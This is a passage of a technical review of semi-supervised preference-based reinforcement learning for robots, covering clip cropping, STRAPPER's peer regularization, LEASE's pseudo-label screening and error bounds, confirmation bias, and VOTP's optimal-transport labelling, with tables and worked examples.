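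More crops per label don't reliably help. The method in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) collects labels only on the robot's most recent behaviour and makes 20 crops of 35 to 45 steps from each labelled pair of 50-step segments. Cropping improved results on most tasks. Among 0, 10, 20 and 100 crops per pair, 20 was usually a good choice, and more crops didn't guarantee a better policy, which is unsurprising because the crops overlap so heavily. SURF makes only one crop of each pair at a time, but it draws a new one at each update, so its reward model is still trained on many versions of the pair.

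Scripts supplied the labels in all of these tests. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) is a rare case that tests cropping with human labels. Its algorithm trains action values directly on preferences, without a separate reward network, and learns offline from the datasets and labels that Kim and colleagues collected. The crops keep 64 of 100 steps, or 32 of 50, and start at the same step for all pairs in a batch. An event on the first of 100 steps therefore appears in only 1 of the 37 possible crops. The scores below are averages over five runs.

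| Dataset | Human labels | Without cropping | With cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 500 | 70.5 | 73.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 100 | 51.3 | 74.5 |
| Walker2D, medium-replay | 500 | 58.5 | 59.9 |
| Walker2D, medium-expert | 100 | 108.9 | 108.5 |
| Lift a cube, proficient operators | 100 | 98.0 | 97.6 |
| Lift a cube, mixed operators | 500 | 84.8 | 87.2 |
| Move a can, proficient operators | 100 | 68.6 | 74.8 |
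| Move a can, mixed operators | 500 | 53.2 | 57.6 |

The average rose from 74.2 to 79.2, but about half of that gain came from one Hopper dataset, where the standard deviations across runs were 17 and 10. Most of the other differences were smaller than the spread between runs. Cropping also clearly helped a standard reward model on Hopper, but had less effect on the can tasks.

These results are mildly reassuring. If cropping out a grasp at the edge of a clip did serious damage, scores on the lifting and can tasks should have fallen, but the largest drop was 0.4 points. Without a zero-reward control, however, it is unclear how much the labels affected these scores, since a policy that only copies proficient operators may lift the cube nearly every time.

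Cropping also doesn't suit models like *Preference Transformer*, because cutting the start of a clip can change their scores for the remaining steps. *Inverse Preference Learning* uses cropping only with models that score each step independently.

### Nearly identical clips with opposite labels

Kang, He and colleagues (2023), in *STRAPPER*, object to consistency regularization for preferences more generally. They imagine three clips of driving. In clip A, the car drives straight. Clip B is almost the same, but at one step the car fails to avoid a pedestrian. In clip C, the car weaves but avoids everyone. A person prefers A to C, and C to B.

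The pairs (A, C) and (B, C) are nearly identical but have opposite labels, so a loss that rewards similar predictions for similar pairs will push one prediction toward the wrong label. Kang and colleagues call this the similarity trap. They add that comparing A directly with B is also hard. A half-trained model will probably rate the two equally, and training on that prediction makes it harder for the model to learn that the pedestrian mattered.

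The objection draws on a theory of why consistency regularization normally works. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) proved that training on pseudo-labels can correct many of the wrong labels under two assumptions about the data. They call two examples neighbours if some altered copy of one is close to some altered copy of the other.

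The expansion assumption concerns examples of the same class. For any set *V* that holds at most a fraction *a* of class *i*, the set's neighbourhood 𝒩(*V*) must be larger by a factor *c* > 1, unless it already covers the class:

$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\, 1\}$$

Suppose 10% of a class has wrong pseudo-labels and *c* = 3. The neighbourhood of those examples covers at least 30% of the class, so it includes correctly labelled examples that make up at least 20% of the class. The consistency loss penalises different predictions for neighbours, and the model tends to settle on the label of the larger, correct group.

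The separation assumption concerns different classes. If *G*\* gives the true label and ℬ(*x*) is the set of points close to altered copies of *x*, then

$$\Pr_x\bigl[\,\exists\, x' \in \mathcal{B}(x):\; G^*(x') \ne G^*(x)\,\bigr] \le \mu$$

for some very small μ. In words, altering an example should almost never change its true label. Where it does, the consistency loss carries labels across the boundary between the classes. Kang and colleagues argue that the similarity trap breaks this assumption.

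Even without a fatal mistake, a small change to a pair of clips can flip the preference if their total rewards are nearly equal. Few photographs lie halfway between a cat and a dog, but a replay buffer can hold many such pairs. SURF's confidence threshold leaves out pairs whose predicted totals are close, which should remove many of these cases. It doesn't protect against a fatal step that the model hasn't learned to recognise, because the model can then be very confident that B beats C and still be wrong.

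Small changes matter more in a segment than in an image because a single coordinate can decide whether a gripper holds an object, whereas a single pixel hardly ever decides whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. Kang and colleagues give a weaker reason, that a segment has far fewer dimensions than an image. A 50-step Meta-World segment contains 2,150 numbers and a pair contains 4,300, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture.

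The driving example also shows a limit of the reward model itself. SURF bounds each step's score between −1 and 1, so the fatal step in a 50-step clip can lower B's total by at most 2 points relative to C's. If B's other 49 steps each score more than about 0.04 higher than C's, B has the higher total whatever the model learns about pedestrians. A bounded sum then can't represent that person's choice, and changing the consistency loss wouldn't be enough to fix it.

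### Self-training with a peer term

Kang and colleagues keep the pseudo-labels and consistency training but add a loss term to counter the similarity trap. Their method also builds on PEBBLE, and it uses one model to assign pseudo-labels and another to learn from them.

1. A labelling model (they call it the teacher model, though no person is involved) trains on the labelled pairs.
2. It predicts a preference for each unlabelled pair. The pseudo-label is the predicted probability, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.
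3. A student model trains on the labelled and pseudo-labelled pairs together, with altered segments for consistency.
4. The student becomes the next labelling model, and the cycle repeats. Its scores also serve as the reward for training the policy.

The new term is called peer regularization. Let *x* be a pair of segments, *P*(*x*) the student's prediction and ỹ the label, whether real or pseudo. The algorithm draws two more examples, *m* and *n*, independently from the mixed data. It takes the pair from *m* and the label from *n*, and subtracts the loss on this random combination:

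$$L_{\text{peer}} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\ell(P(x), \tilde y)\bigr] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{m,n}\bigl[\ell(P(x_m), \tilde y_n)\bigr]$$

The label from *n* is unrelated to the pair from *m*, so a model that fits this label well can't be using the content of the clips. Subtracting the loss penalises the model for fitting it.

For example, suppose labels of 0 and 1 are equally common, which holds on average if the two segments in each pair are in random order. The table shows how the loss for a pair labeled 1 varies with the second segment's total minus the first's.

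| Gap in predicted totals | Ordinary loss | Average loss on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.13 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 2.51 | −2.5 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 1.13 | 1.0 |

The logarithms cancel, and for a gap Δ the difference is simply

$$\ell(P, \tilde y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\ell(P, 0) + \ell(P, 1)\bigr] = -\bigl(\tilde y - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr)\,\Delta$$

The peer term changes how strongly each label affects the model. With the ordinary loss, on a pair with a gap of 5, a correct label has a slope of 0.007 and a wrong one has a slope of 0.993, almost 150 times as large. With the peer term, both have a slope of 0.5. If four out of five labels on similar pairs are right, the correct ones then outweigh the wrong one by four to one at any gap. Pseudo-labels also keep their full effect on pairs the model already ranks confidently, even without an altered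 copy.

The disadvantage is that the loss has no minimum, so the gap keeps growing until something else stops it, such as the bounds on the scores. The peer term therefore encourages the overconfidence that Bai and colleagues tried to prevent by softening the labels. A pseudo-label of 0.8 now pushes the student towards certainty rather than towards a probability of 0.8.

Kang and colleagues welcome this confidence because they expect it to break the false ties between clips like A and B. But under the formula, a label of exactly 0.5 has no effect, and a label of 0.51 pushes the student weakly towards whichever clip the labelling model happened to favour. The student becomes more confident without learning which clip contains the accident. Kang and colleagues also drop unlabelled pairs below a confidence threshold, so an apparent tie would probably never reach the student.

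The idea of a peer term comes from *Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2019), which introduced it for classifiers that learn from partly wrong labels. Liu and Guo prove that the expected peer loss on the noisy labels equals (1 − *e*₊ − *e*₋) times its value on the true labels, where *e*₊ and *e*₋ are the label error rates for the two classes. With 20% errors in each class the factor is 0.6, which is positive, so the same classifier minimises both losses. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, the peer loss reached 87.7% accuracy, against 86.7% for ordinary cross-entropy.

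The proof requires that errors be equally likely on all examples of a class. Liu and Guo leave errors that depend on the example to future work. Kang and colleagues argue that their case meets this requirement because the errors come from the training process, not the data. Their driving example contradicts this argument, since the errors would concentrate on clips with a brief fatal step. If most pseudo-labels on such clips are wrong, the peer term increases the student's confidence in the wrong label.

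### STRAPPER's experiments

Kang and colleagues first added four semi-supervised methods to PEBBLE. One was pseudo-labelling, as in SURF. The other three used consistency regularization: a plain consistency loss without pseudo-labels, FixMatch, and Noisy Student, which trains a student model on altered inputs. The tasks were Walker-walk with 100 labels, Quadruped-walk with 1,000, Window Open with 400 and Button Press with 2,000. An error-free script provided the preference labels, and each result is an average over three runs.

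All four methods improved PEBBLE on the two walking tasks. The consistency methods matched or beat pseudo-labelling there, but did badly on the two manipulation tasks. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity trap, since handling an object requires precision, so a slight difference can ruin an attempt.

The full STRAPPER method then outperformed or roughly matched PEBBLE and SURF on Window Open, Button Press, Drawer Open and Door Open. Kang and colleagues present these results as learning curves and don't state the average gain. On the walking tasks, adding the peer term lowered performance. They argue that small differences are rarely fatal in walking, so the term helps little there and makes the robot explore less. Anyone adopting the method would have to know beforehand which kind of task they have.

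The experiments don't isolate the peer term's effect on manipulation tasks. The consistency methods that failed on those tasks augmented the states with random amplitude scaling, whereas STRAPPER used SURF's temporal crops in the later comparison. STRAPPER's success could come from the better augmentation, the peer term or both.

The scaling was also very mild, with factors between 0.995 and 1.005, which move a point one metre from the origin by at most 5 millimetres. That seems too little to reverse many answers from a script that adds up reward over 50 steps. The failure may have a different cause, such as a loss that smooths away small reward differences that the policy needs for precise movements. With three runs per task, chance could also explain some of it.

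In SURF's own tests, temporal cropping improved PEBBLE on the manipulation task Window Open with 400 labels, although the other consistency methods failed on the same task with the same number of labels. Consistency training can therefore work on a manipulation task if the alteration suits the task.

An independent comparison does fit the division between walking and manipulation. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports SURF ahead of PEBBLE in 9 of 12 locomotion conditions, including Walker-walk with 100 labels (611 against 389). On manipulation, SURF was behind on all three tasks:

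| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Unlock | 2,000 | 74% | 51% |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 58% | 47% |
| Door Open | 3,000 | 80% | 50% |

The standard deviations are around 40 points over five runs, so none of these three differences is reliable by itself. Metcalf and colleagues found SURF slightly ahead on the two manipulation tasks they tried. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of cropping from that of pseudo-labels.

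None of these scripted experiments tests the driving example. A script that adds up rewards doesn't reject a clip for one bad step unless its formula gives that step a huge penalty. So although cropping did well in these experiments, they are weak evidence that it is safe with human labelers, or that the similarity trap caused the other consistency methods' poor results.

The problem also appears to exist outside these scripts. On Cheetah-run, the script in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* ranked a clip of the robot lying down while still moving forward above one of it standing still, because its reward counts only forward speed. People would typically make the opposite choice. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found a closer match to the similarity trap on a real robot arm. A reward model trained on many robots and tasks gave one failed attempt at pouring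 a progress score of 0.77 based only on the cup's movement, whereas a human judge had given it 0.4. After further training that included failures an operator had deliberately produced by guiding the arm by hand, the model's score ended close to the human's.

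## Screening pseudo-labels, and how the wrong ones spread

A high confidence threshold doesn't keep out every bad pseudo-label, because a reward model can be confidently wrong. Researchers working with photographs met this problem earlier. According to *An Uncertainty-Aware Pseudo-Label Selection Framework using Regularized Conformal Prediction* (2023), Rizve and colleagues argued in 2021 that pseudo-labelling does badly when a network's probabilities don't match how often it is right. They added a measure of the network's uncertainty to the usual confidence test. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to robot preferences.

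### LEASE's two tests

LEASE works offline, from recorded behaviour without rewards and, in the main experiments, 100 labelled pairs.

1. Seven networks learn from the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. The best five serve as the dynamics model.
2. Three reward models train on the labelled pairs.
3. While the policy trains, it periodically acts inside the dynamics model. These simulated runs supply unlabelled pairs of segments.
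4. The reward models assign a pseudo-label to each pair, and the algorithm keeps the pairs that pass two tests.
5. The reward models train on the labelled pairs and the kept ones, and the policy continues training with the updated reward.

Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be the probabilities that the three reward models give to the segment the ensemble favours. The algorithm keeps the pair if

$$\operatorname{mean}(p_1,p_2,p_3) > \kappa_p \quad\text{and}\quad \operatorname{std}(p_1,p_2,p_3) < \kappa_\tau$$

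Liu and colleagues set the confidence threshold κₚ to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.95 for manipulation. The limit on the spread, κ_τ, depends on the offline algorithm that trains the policy. It is 0.08 with IQL and 0.05 with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of actions that the recordings don't contain.

Suppose the three models give probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.80. Their mean is 0.92, which passes the locomotion threshold, but their standard deviation is about 0.085, so the pair fails the spread test. A confidence of 0.85 requires a gap of only 1.7 between the summed rewards, compared with 4.6 for SURF's usual threshold of 0.99. LEASE therefore accepts labels with much lower confidence than SURF does and relies on the spread test to catch the wrong ones.

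At the stricter threshold, the spread test adds little to the confidence test. Three probabilities that average 0.95 are most spread out when they are 1, 1 and 0.85, because none can exceed 1. Their standard deviation is then 0.07, or 0.087 with the sample formula. The limit in the manipulation runs with IQL is 0.08, so the spread test can reject almost nothing that has passed the confidence test.

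### How many labels the screen gets right

Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on three Adroit tasks, in which a simulated human-like hand twirls a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. A script supplied the true answers.

| Task | Both tests | Confidence only | Spread only | No screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 87.3% | 85.9% | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| Door | 89.3% | 87.8% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
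| Hammer | 85.5% | 84.4% | 82.5% | 83.6% |
| Average | 87.4% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 85.4% |

The paper's text reports improvements of 4.5%, 2.8% and 6.9%, but its table doesn't support those figures. In the table, accuracy is 0.5, 3.4 and 1.9 percentage points higher with both tests than with no screen. The reported figures don't match the relative gains in accuracy (0.6%, 4.0% and 2.3%) or the relative reductions in error (4%, 24% and 12%) either. On average, the screen lowered the error rate from 14.6% to 12.6%.

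If the reward models' probabilities were accurate, at least 95% of the pairs with confidence above 0.95 would have the right label. Only 87.4% did, so the error rate was more than twice what that confidence implies. The spread test did not help by itself, probably because three networks trained on the same 100 labels can easily agree on a wrong answer.

An error rate near 13% may be high enough to harm the reward model. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that Bradley-Terry reward models get worse once more than 10% of their labels are wrong. On all three Adroit tasks, the error rate is above 10% even after screening.

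Liu and colleagues also compared predicted rewards with the true reward at 500 unseen data points from each of two locomotion datasets, hopper-medium-expert and halfcheetah-medium-expert. Predictions from the model trained with screened pseudo-labels followed the true reward most closely, ahead of those from a model trained on the 100 labels alone. Predictions from the model trained with unscreened pseudo-labels followed it least closely and fell into a narrow range.

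Liu and colleagues attribute the narrow range to wrong labels. A two-point difference in accuracy seems too small to explain it, though they measured accuracy on other tasks. The screen may instead help by removing near-ties. Without it, a pair with a probability of 0.51 gets a label of 1, and a small change in the model can flip that label in the next round. Contradictory labels narrow the range of predicted totals.

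The damage to the reward hardly reached the policy:

| Dataset and algorithm | 100 labels only | Unscreened pseudo-labels | Screened pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-expert, CQL | 53.6 | 55.0 | 56.4 |
| Hopper medium-expert, IQL | 56.0 | 53.9 | 55.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, CQL | 48.3 | 49.9 | 53.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, IQL | 59.1 | 54.5 | 60.2 |

With CQL, the policies trained on the poor rewards learned from unscreened pseudo-labels did slightly better than those trained without pseudo-labels. The hopper scores may depend very little on the reward. When Luu and colleagues ran IQL on hopper-medium-expert with every reward set to zero, the policy scored 53.6, about the same as each of the three IQL policies in the table.

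The choice of thresholds also matters. Liu and colleagues tried all four combinations of two confidence thresholds and two spread limits with CQL. On walker2d-medium the scores, from best to worst, were 78.4, 72.4, 70.6 and 70.3, compared with 77.4 for training on the 100 labels alone. On the pen task they were 130.6, 127.0, 125.8 and 122.9, compared with 128.1. Only one combination beat the baseline on each dataset, and the best confidence threshold was 0.85 for walking and 0.95 for the pen. The main results use these best settings, but someone teaching a robot a new task couldn't find them this way because they would have no true return to measure.

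### What an error rate does to the reward model

Liu and colleagues analyze mathematically how wrong labels affect the reward, starting from the difference between the measured training loss and the loss the same pairs would have with true labels. If the summed rewards in a pair differ by Δ, the losses for the two possible labels differ by exactly |Δ|. A wrong pseudo-label on a pair with a gap of 5 therefore makes the measured loss 5 lower than it would be with the true label.

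Suppose a fraction η of the pseudo-labels is wrong and no loss exceeds Ω. Then the average loss with pseudo-labels, L̂ᵤ, and the average loss with true labels, L̂′ᵤ, satisfy

$$\bigl|\hat L_u - \hat L'_u\bigr| \le \eta\,\Omega$$

A confidence screen lowers η, but it also selects pairs on which an error produces a large loss. High confidence limits the loss on the pseudo-label, and Liu and colleagues argue that it therefore keeps Ω from growing too large. But their proof relies on the loss on the true label, which is largest when the model is confident and wrong. When a single network is wrong with confidence above 0.85, that loss is at least 1.9, and above 0.95 it is at least 3.0.

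The error rate then enters a bound on *L*, the loss to expect on new pairs. With *N*ₗ true labels and *N*ᵤ pseudo-labels, the following holds with probability 1 − δ:

$$L \le \hat L + \eta\,\Omega + 4\hat{\mathfrak R} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2(N_l+N_u)}}$$

L̂ is the loss on the training data, and ℜ̂ measures how well the reward model could fit random labels. The last term is the uncertainty from having a limited sample. Adding unlabelled pairs shrinks this term but not ηΩ.

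Consider an example with 100 true labels and 10,000 pseudo-labels, 13% of which are wrong. Here δ is 0.05, and the losses are rescaled so that Ω is 1, since the standard form of this theorem requires losses between 0 and 1. With the true labels alone, the last term of the bound is 0.41. Adding the pseudo-labels reduces that term to 0.04 but adds 0.13 for their errors, for a total of 0.17, so by this bound, using them is better.

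A million pseudo-labels would lower the total only to about 0.134, and no number could bring it below 0.13. About 980 true labels would reach 0.13 without any pseudo-labels, so if the other terms stay the same, an unlimited supply of these pseudo-labels would help no more than 980 true labels. At the error rates in the Adroit table, that limit is about 780 true labels without the screen and 1,050 with it.

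These figures illustrate the formula and don't predict how a real robot will perform. The bound describes a worst case, and it requires the pairs to be independent samples of the behaviour that matters, although a learned dynamics model generated most of them. Most importantly, Liu and colleagues assume the error rate η rather than deriving it from the number of true labels, so an engineer can't use the formula to predict whether a model trained on 100 labels, or on 10, will get 13% or 40% of its pseudo-labels wrong.

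### From the reward to the policy

A second bound concerns how much worse the learned policy can be than the policy that recorded the data. Let ε be the size of the average difference between the learned and true rewards over the recordings. The shortfall in return is then at most

$$\xi + \frac{1 + C}{1-\gamma}\;\varepsilon$$

Here ξ is the shortfall from the offline algorithm itself, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The mismatch coefficient *C* is the average reward error where the learned policy goes, divided by the average reward error in the recordings.

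With the common choice γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is also 100. An average error of 0.01 could lower the return by up to 2 points when *C* is 1, and by up to 11 points when *C* is 10. Errors accumulate over many steps, and they lower the return more when the policy moves away from the recorded behaviour.

The mismatch coefficient *C* can be very large even when the learned reward's average error is small. Suppose the model overrates half of the recorded states by 0.2 and underrates the other half by 0.2. The errors cancel, so ε is zero. But a policy that maximises the learned reward moves towards the overrated half, where the average error is 0.2. *C* would then be infinite, so the bound would provide no guarantee.

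Liu and colleagues then bound ε by a quantity that shrinks as the number of preference labels grows. This part of the theory doesn't work. The final formula contains no term for wrong pseudo-labels, although the method depends on pseudo-labels. One step of the proof also uses 1/4 as the minimum slope of the preference predictor, when 1/4 is actually the maximum.

Changing the constant can't repair the result. Predictions depend only on the difference between two clips' total rewards, so adding 0.5 to every step's learned reward leaves predictions for clips of equal length unchanged but changes the average reward error by 0.5. So no number of comparisons can guarantee a small ε unless some other rule fixes the overall level of the reward. The formula with *C* and γ still describes how reward errors affect the policy, but it doesn't guarantee that LEASE keeps those errors small.

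### Two feedback loops

The bounds treat the error rate as fixed, but it can change during training because the model's mistakes become part of its own training data. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) measured this confirmation bias on CIFAR-10 by tracking how certain a network was about the images it got wrong. That certainty rose sharply during training.

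Having fewer labels made the problem much worse. Basic pseudo-labelling had an error of 11.4% with 4,000 labels and 52.4% with 500. Training on the 500 labels alone gave an error of 43.6%, though on a different set of images, so the pseudo-labels seem to have increased the error. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that pseudo-label accuracy on images falls abruptly as true labels become fewer.

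The damage depends on how the errors are distributed. In the earlier example, 13% of 10,000 pseudo-labels is 1,300 wrong labels, or 13 for every true label. If the errors were scattered at random, about 87 of every 100 labels on similar pairs would still be right, and the model could learn the majority answer. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) similarly argues that, in language models, the effects of pseudo-labels on the network partly cancel when the labels are close to random.

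A reward model's errors are unlikely to be random, because they come from something it hasn't learned. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs include a fall, and all 1,300 errors are among them. Then 65% of the pseudo-labels about falls are wrong, and training on them consistently pushes the model toward the wrong preference. If a fifth of the 100 true labels also involve falls, the combined set has 720 correct labels about falls and 1,300 wrong ones.

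LEASE averages the losses on true labels and pseudo-labels separately instead of pooling them, so each true label in this example has 100 times the weight of a pseudo-label. The correct labels about falls then outweigh the wrong ones by 2,700 to 1,300. This could still fail if the network memorises the 20 pairs with true labels and fits the pseudo-labels everywhere else.

In the first feedback loop, the reward model learns from labels it produced itself. The second loop runs through the policy. If the reward model overrates leaning forward, the policy learns to lean, and most new clips show the robot leaning. The reward model then mostly labels pairs in which both clips show leaning, so pairs that could expose its error become rare.

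LEASE contains both loops, because the current policy generates the unlabelled pairs. Liu and colleagues observed that CQL keeps the policy cautious, so its simulated behaviour is more concentrated and the reward models' predictions differ less. They therefore set a tighter spread limit for CQL. Predictions can move closer together simply because the data have become narrower, without any new information about the task.

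Self-training doesn't always make a reward model overconfident. The smaller language model that He and colleagues trained started from 175,000 labelled comparisons and was underconfident at first. After three rounds of self-training, it was more accurate, and its probabilities matched its accuracy more closely. But He and colleagues warn that a model that starts with few labels may produce poor pseudo-labels and pass its errors on through training.

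### When pseudo-labels made the robot worse

Luu and colleagues provide the clearest example of such a failure in robot control. They gave several offline methods the same 10 labelled pairs and trained every policy with IQL. One baseline was an ordinary reward model trained on those labels. Another added SURF's pseudo-labels, using the better of two thresholds, 0.99 and 0.999. The scores below are averages over five runs.

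| Dataset | All rewards zero | 10 labels | 10 labels with SURF | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 28.0 | 36.5 | 9.3 | 87.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | 89.1 | 65.5 | 104.5 |
| Walker2D, medium-replay | 19.4 | 32.4 | 64.9 | 72.6 |
| Walker2D, medium-expert | 100.7 | 103.4 | 103.2 | 109.9 |
| Four Meta-World tasks, average | 51.4 | 31.0 | 49.0 | 71.0 |

On the medium-replay dataset, which contains all the data collected while training a policy partway, SURF cut the hopper's score from 36.5 to 9.3. The standard deviation across the five SURF runs was only 0.6, so the drop wasn't due to one unlucky run. The policy also did much worse than one trained with no reward, which means the learned reward was misleading.

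The drop on hopper-medium-expert, from 89.1 to 65.5, is less certain because the standard deviations were 18 and 17. But the unlabelled pairs were useful there, since the ordinary reward model reached 101.9 when Luu and colleagues gave those pairs correct labels from a script. Either SURF's labels were wrong too often, or another part of its reward training caused the drop.

SURF doubled the score on walker2d-medium-replay, so pseudo-labels from a model with 10 true labels can also help a great deal. The apparent gain on Meta-World is less impressive. The reward trained on 10 labels did worse than a reward of zero, and SURF only brought the average back to roughly the zero-reward level. (The four SURF scores average 49.0, although the paper prints 51.0.)

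Luu and colleagues suggest that inaccurate pseudo-labels from SURF led to confirmation bias on the hopper tasks. They didn't measure the accuracy of those labels, although they did for their own method, which infers labels by matching video clips. Their explanation is plausible because, with only 10 pairs to fit, even a threshold of 0.999 may accept many wrong labels.

Another possible explanation is that the learned reward is negative at most steps. A hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so falling early would then give a higher return than staying upright. Preference labels don't rule this out, because they don't determine the overall level of the reward. A policy trained on the negated true reward scored 0.6 on hopper-medium-replay, which shows how badly a policy can do when the reward is negative. The ordinary reward model has the same ambiguity, but differences in how the two methods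 train and scale their rewards could make it worse for one of them.

Luu and colleagues used human labels for the medium-replay dataset because scripted labels were ineffective even in large quantities. The model could also have copied errors or unusual judgements in those 10 human answers into thousands of pseudo-labels. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could record the accuracy of the accepted labels after each round, the model's confidence in the wrong ones, and the average learned reward.

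### What can interrupt the loop

The most direct way to correct the mistakes is to collect new true labels, as online training does. If the reward overrates leaning forward, the policy soon leans forward often, and a teacher who sees this can reject it. The second feedback loop, which would otherwise reinforce the mistake, then exposes it. In offline training, the robot never tries the behaviour that the reward overrates, and the teacher usually stops answering before the reward model starts labelling.

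New labels help most when they go to the pairs whose wrong pseudo-labels do the most harm to training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studied a form of reinforcement learning in which a language model trains on its own guesses at the correct answers. Errors in these pseudo-labels were the main cause of training collapse. When only a limited number of errors could be corrected, it worked best to correct those that changed the learning signal most. Training still collapsed when errors were corrected at random. The experiment used the true answers to find the most harmful errors, so it shows what good selection could achieve but not how to find those errors when the true answers are unknown.

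SURF has the teacher label pairs on which the reward models disagree, so it won't reliably find the most dangerous pseudo-labels, which are the wrong ones on which the models confidently agree. An engineer could use part of the label budget to check a random sample of accepted pseudo-labels. If 13% are wrong, checking 20 gives a 94% chance of finding at least one error. Checking 100 would estimate the error rate to within about 7 percentage points, and that estimate would replace the value that Liu and colleagues have to assume.

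Engineers can also give the true labels more influence. When Arazo and colleagues trained on 500 labelled images, a batch of 100 images contained only about one true label. Requiring at least 16 per batch cut the error from 32.1% to 13.7%, in a version that also blended images and their labels to reduce overconfidence. Requiring 64 gave a higher error than requiring 16, at 19.4%.

Another approach is to stop old errors from surviving in the network. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that learn individual users' preferences. It uses only true labels to convert reward scores into probabilities. Before each round, it replaces all the pseudo-labels and restarts the reward model from random weights. With 25 labelled pairs per user, it reached 83.0% accuracy on real users' choices between chatbot answers, against 81.3% for the best alternative. The standard deviation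 was 3.0 points, and the gain can't be credited to these precautions alone.

Restarting the network removes errors stored in its weights, but training on the previous round's pseudo-labels can reintroduce them. Xu and colleagues also convert scores into probabilities using the same true labels that the reward model trains on. A robot's reward model that has fitted all 10 of its labels would look perfectly accurate on them. A reliable conversion would need some labels that the model hasn't seen, which are hard to spare from such a small set.

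A cautious reward estimate can reduce the effect of the reward model's mistakes on the policy. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers recordings in which only some steps have known rewards. For the other steps, it uses a lower bound on the plausible reward instead of the best guess. In simulations, this beat ordinary pseudo-rewards by the widest margin when the data covered fewer of the possible actions. Applied to preferences, the same idea would discourage a policy from seeking out states whose high predicted reward is uncertain. If uncertainty were measured only by disagreement among reward models, this would not help with a mistake they all share.

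## Inferring labels by matching, ranking and synthesis

Reward models that learn from the same few preference labels can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that a pseudo-label is right. Extra labels can also come from outside the reward model. An algorithm can compare new clips with clips a teacher has already judged, deduce further preferences from a ranking, or generate new clips that should be better than the old ones. These labels can be wrong too, but their errors don't come from the reward model's own predictions, so training doesn't reinforce them in the same way.

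### Matching clips by optimal transport

Luu and colleagues call their method Video-based Optimal Transport Preference (VOTP). If one unlabelled clip in a pair looks like the clips a teacher preferred and the other looks like the clips the teacher rejected, VOTP labels the first as preferred.

VOTP compares clips using S3D, a video network that other researchers had trained on a large collection of clips of people doing everyday tasks. S3D turns each clip into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how much the clips differ. S3D needs no further training on the robot.

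VOTP then matches the clips by optimal transport, which is the problem of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Imagine several heaps of sand and several holes to fill. A transport plan states how much sand goes from each heap to each hole, and the cost is the amount moved times the distance. In VOTP the heaps are the *N* labelled clips, the holes are the *M* unlabelled ones, and the distance comes from S3D. The plan μ minimises

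$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{M} c_{ik}\,\mu_{ik}$$

where every labelled clip must send out 1/*N* of the material and every unlabelled clip must receive 1/*M*.

In one labelled pair, the gripper misses a drawer handle in clip F and pulls the drawer open in clip G, and the teacher prefers G. The distances to two unlabelled clips, A and B, are as follows.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| F (rejected) | 4 | 6 |
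| G (preferred) | 3 | 1 |

A and B are both closer to G, the success, than to F, the miss, so copying the nearest clip's label would mark both as good. In the transport plan, F and G each send half of the material, and A and B each receive half. Sending F to A and G to B gives a weighted distance of ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5, while sending F to B and G to A gives ½ × 6 + ½ × 3 = 4.5. The plan with the smaller distance matches A with the miss and B with the success.

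A preference matrix *R* records the teacher's answers. *R*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the teacher preferred clip *j* to clip *i*, −1 for the opposite answer, and 0 if the teacher called them equal or never compared them. The score for the unlabelled pair is

$$S(A,B) = \sum_{i,j} R_{ij}\,\bigl(\mu_{iA}\,\mu_{jB} - \mu_{iB}\,\mu_{jA}\bigr)$$

With the lower-cost plan, the terms for (F, G) and (G, F) each contribute 0.25, so *S* is 0.5. VOTP divides this by the largest possible score, also 0.5 here, to get 1. The positive sign means that B is better. VOTP keeps the label only if the score's absolute value reaches a threshold.

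In practice, Luu and colleagues use Sinkhorn's algorithm, which finds a slightly blurred plan much faster than an exact solver finds the lowest-cost one. It adds a term with weight ε that favours spreading the material out. With ε = 2, F sends about 0.37 to A and 0.13 to B, and the score drops from 1 to 0.46. Blurring also makes small cost differences count for less. If the two plans had differed in cost by 0.2 instead of 2, an exact solver would still have given a score of 1, but the blurred score would be 0.05.

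The main experiments use ten labelled pairs and process one unlabelled pair at a time. An exact plan would therefore divide the 20 labelled clips equally between A and B. A labelled pair affects the score only if its two clips go to different sides. The score is the number of labelled pairs that favour B minus the number that favour A, divided by ten. Luu and colleagues used thresholds from 0.35 to 0.45 on Meta-World, so assigning a label there requires a margin of roughly four pairs out of ten. On D4RL, the thresholds were 0.15 and 0.2, so a margin of two was enough.

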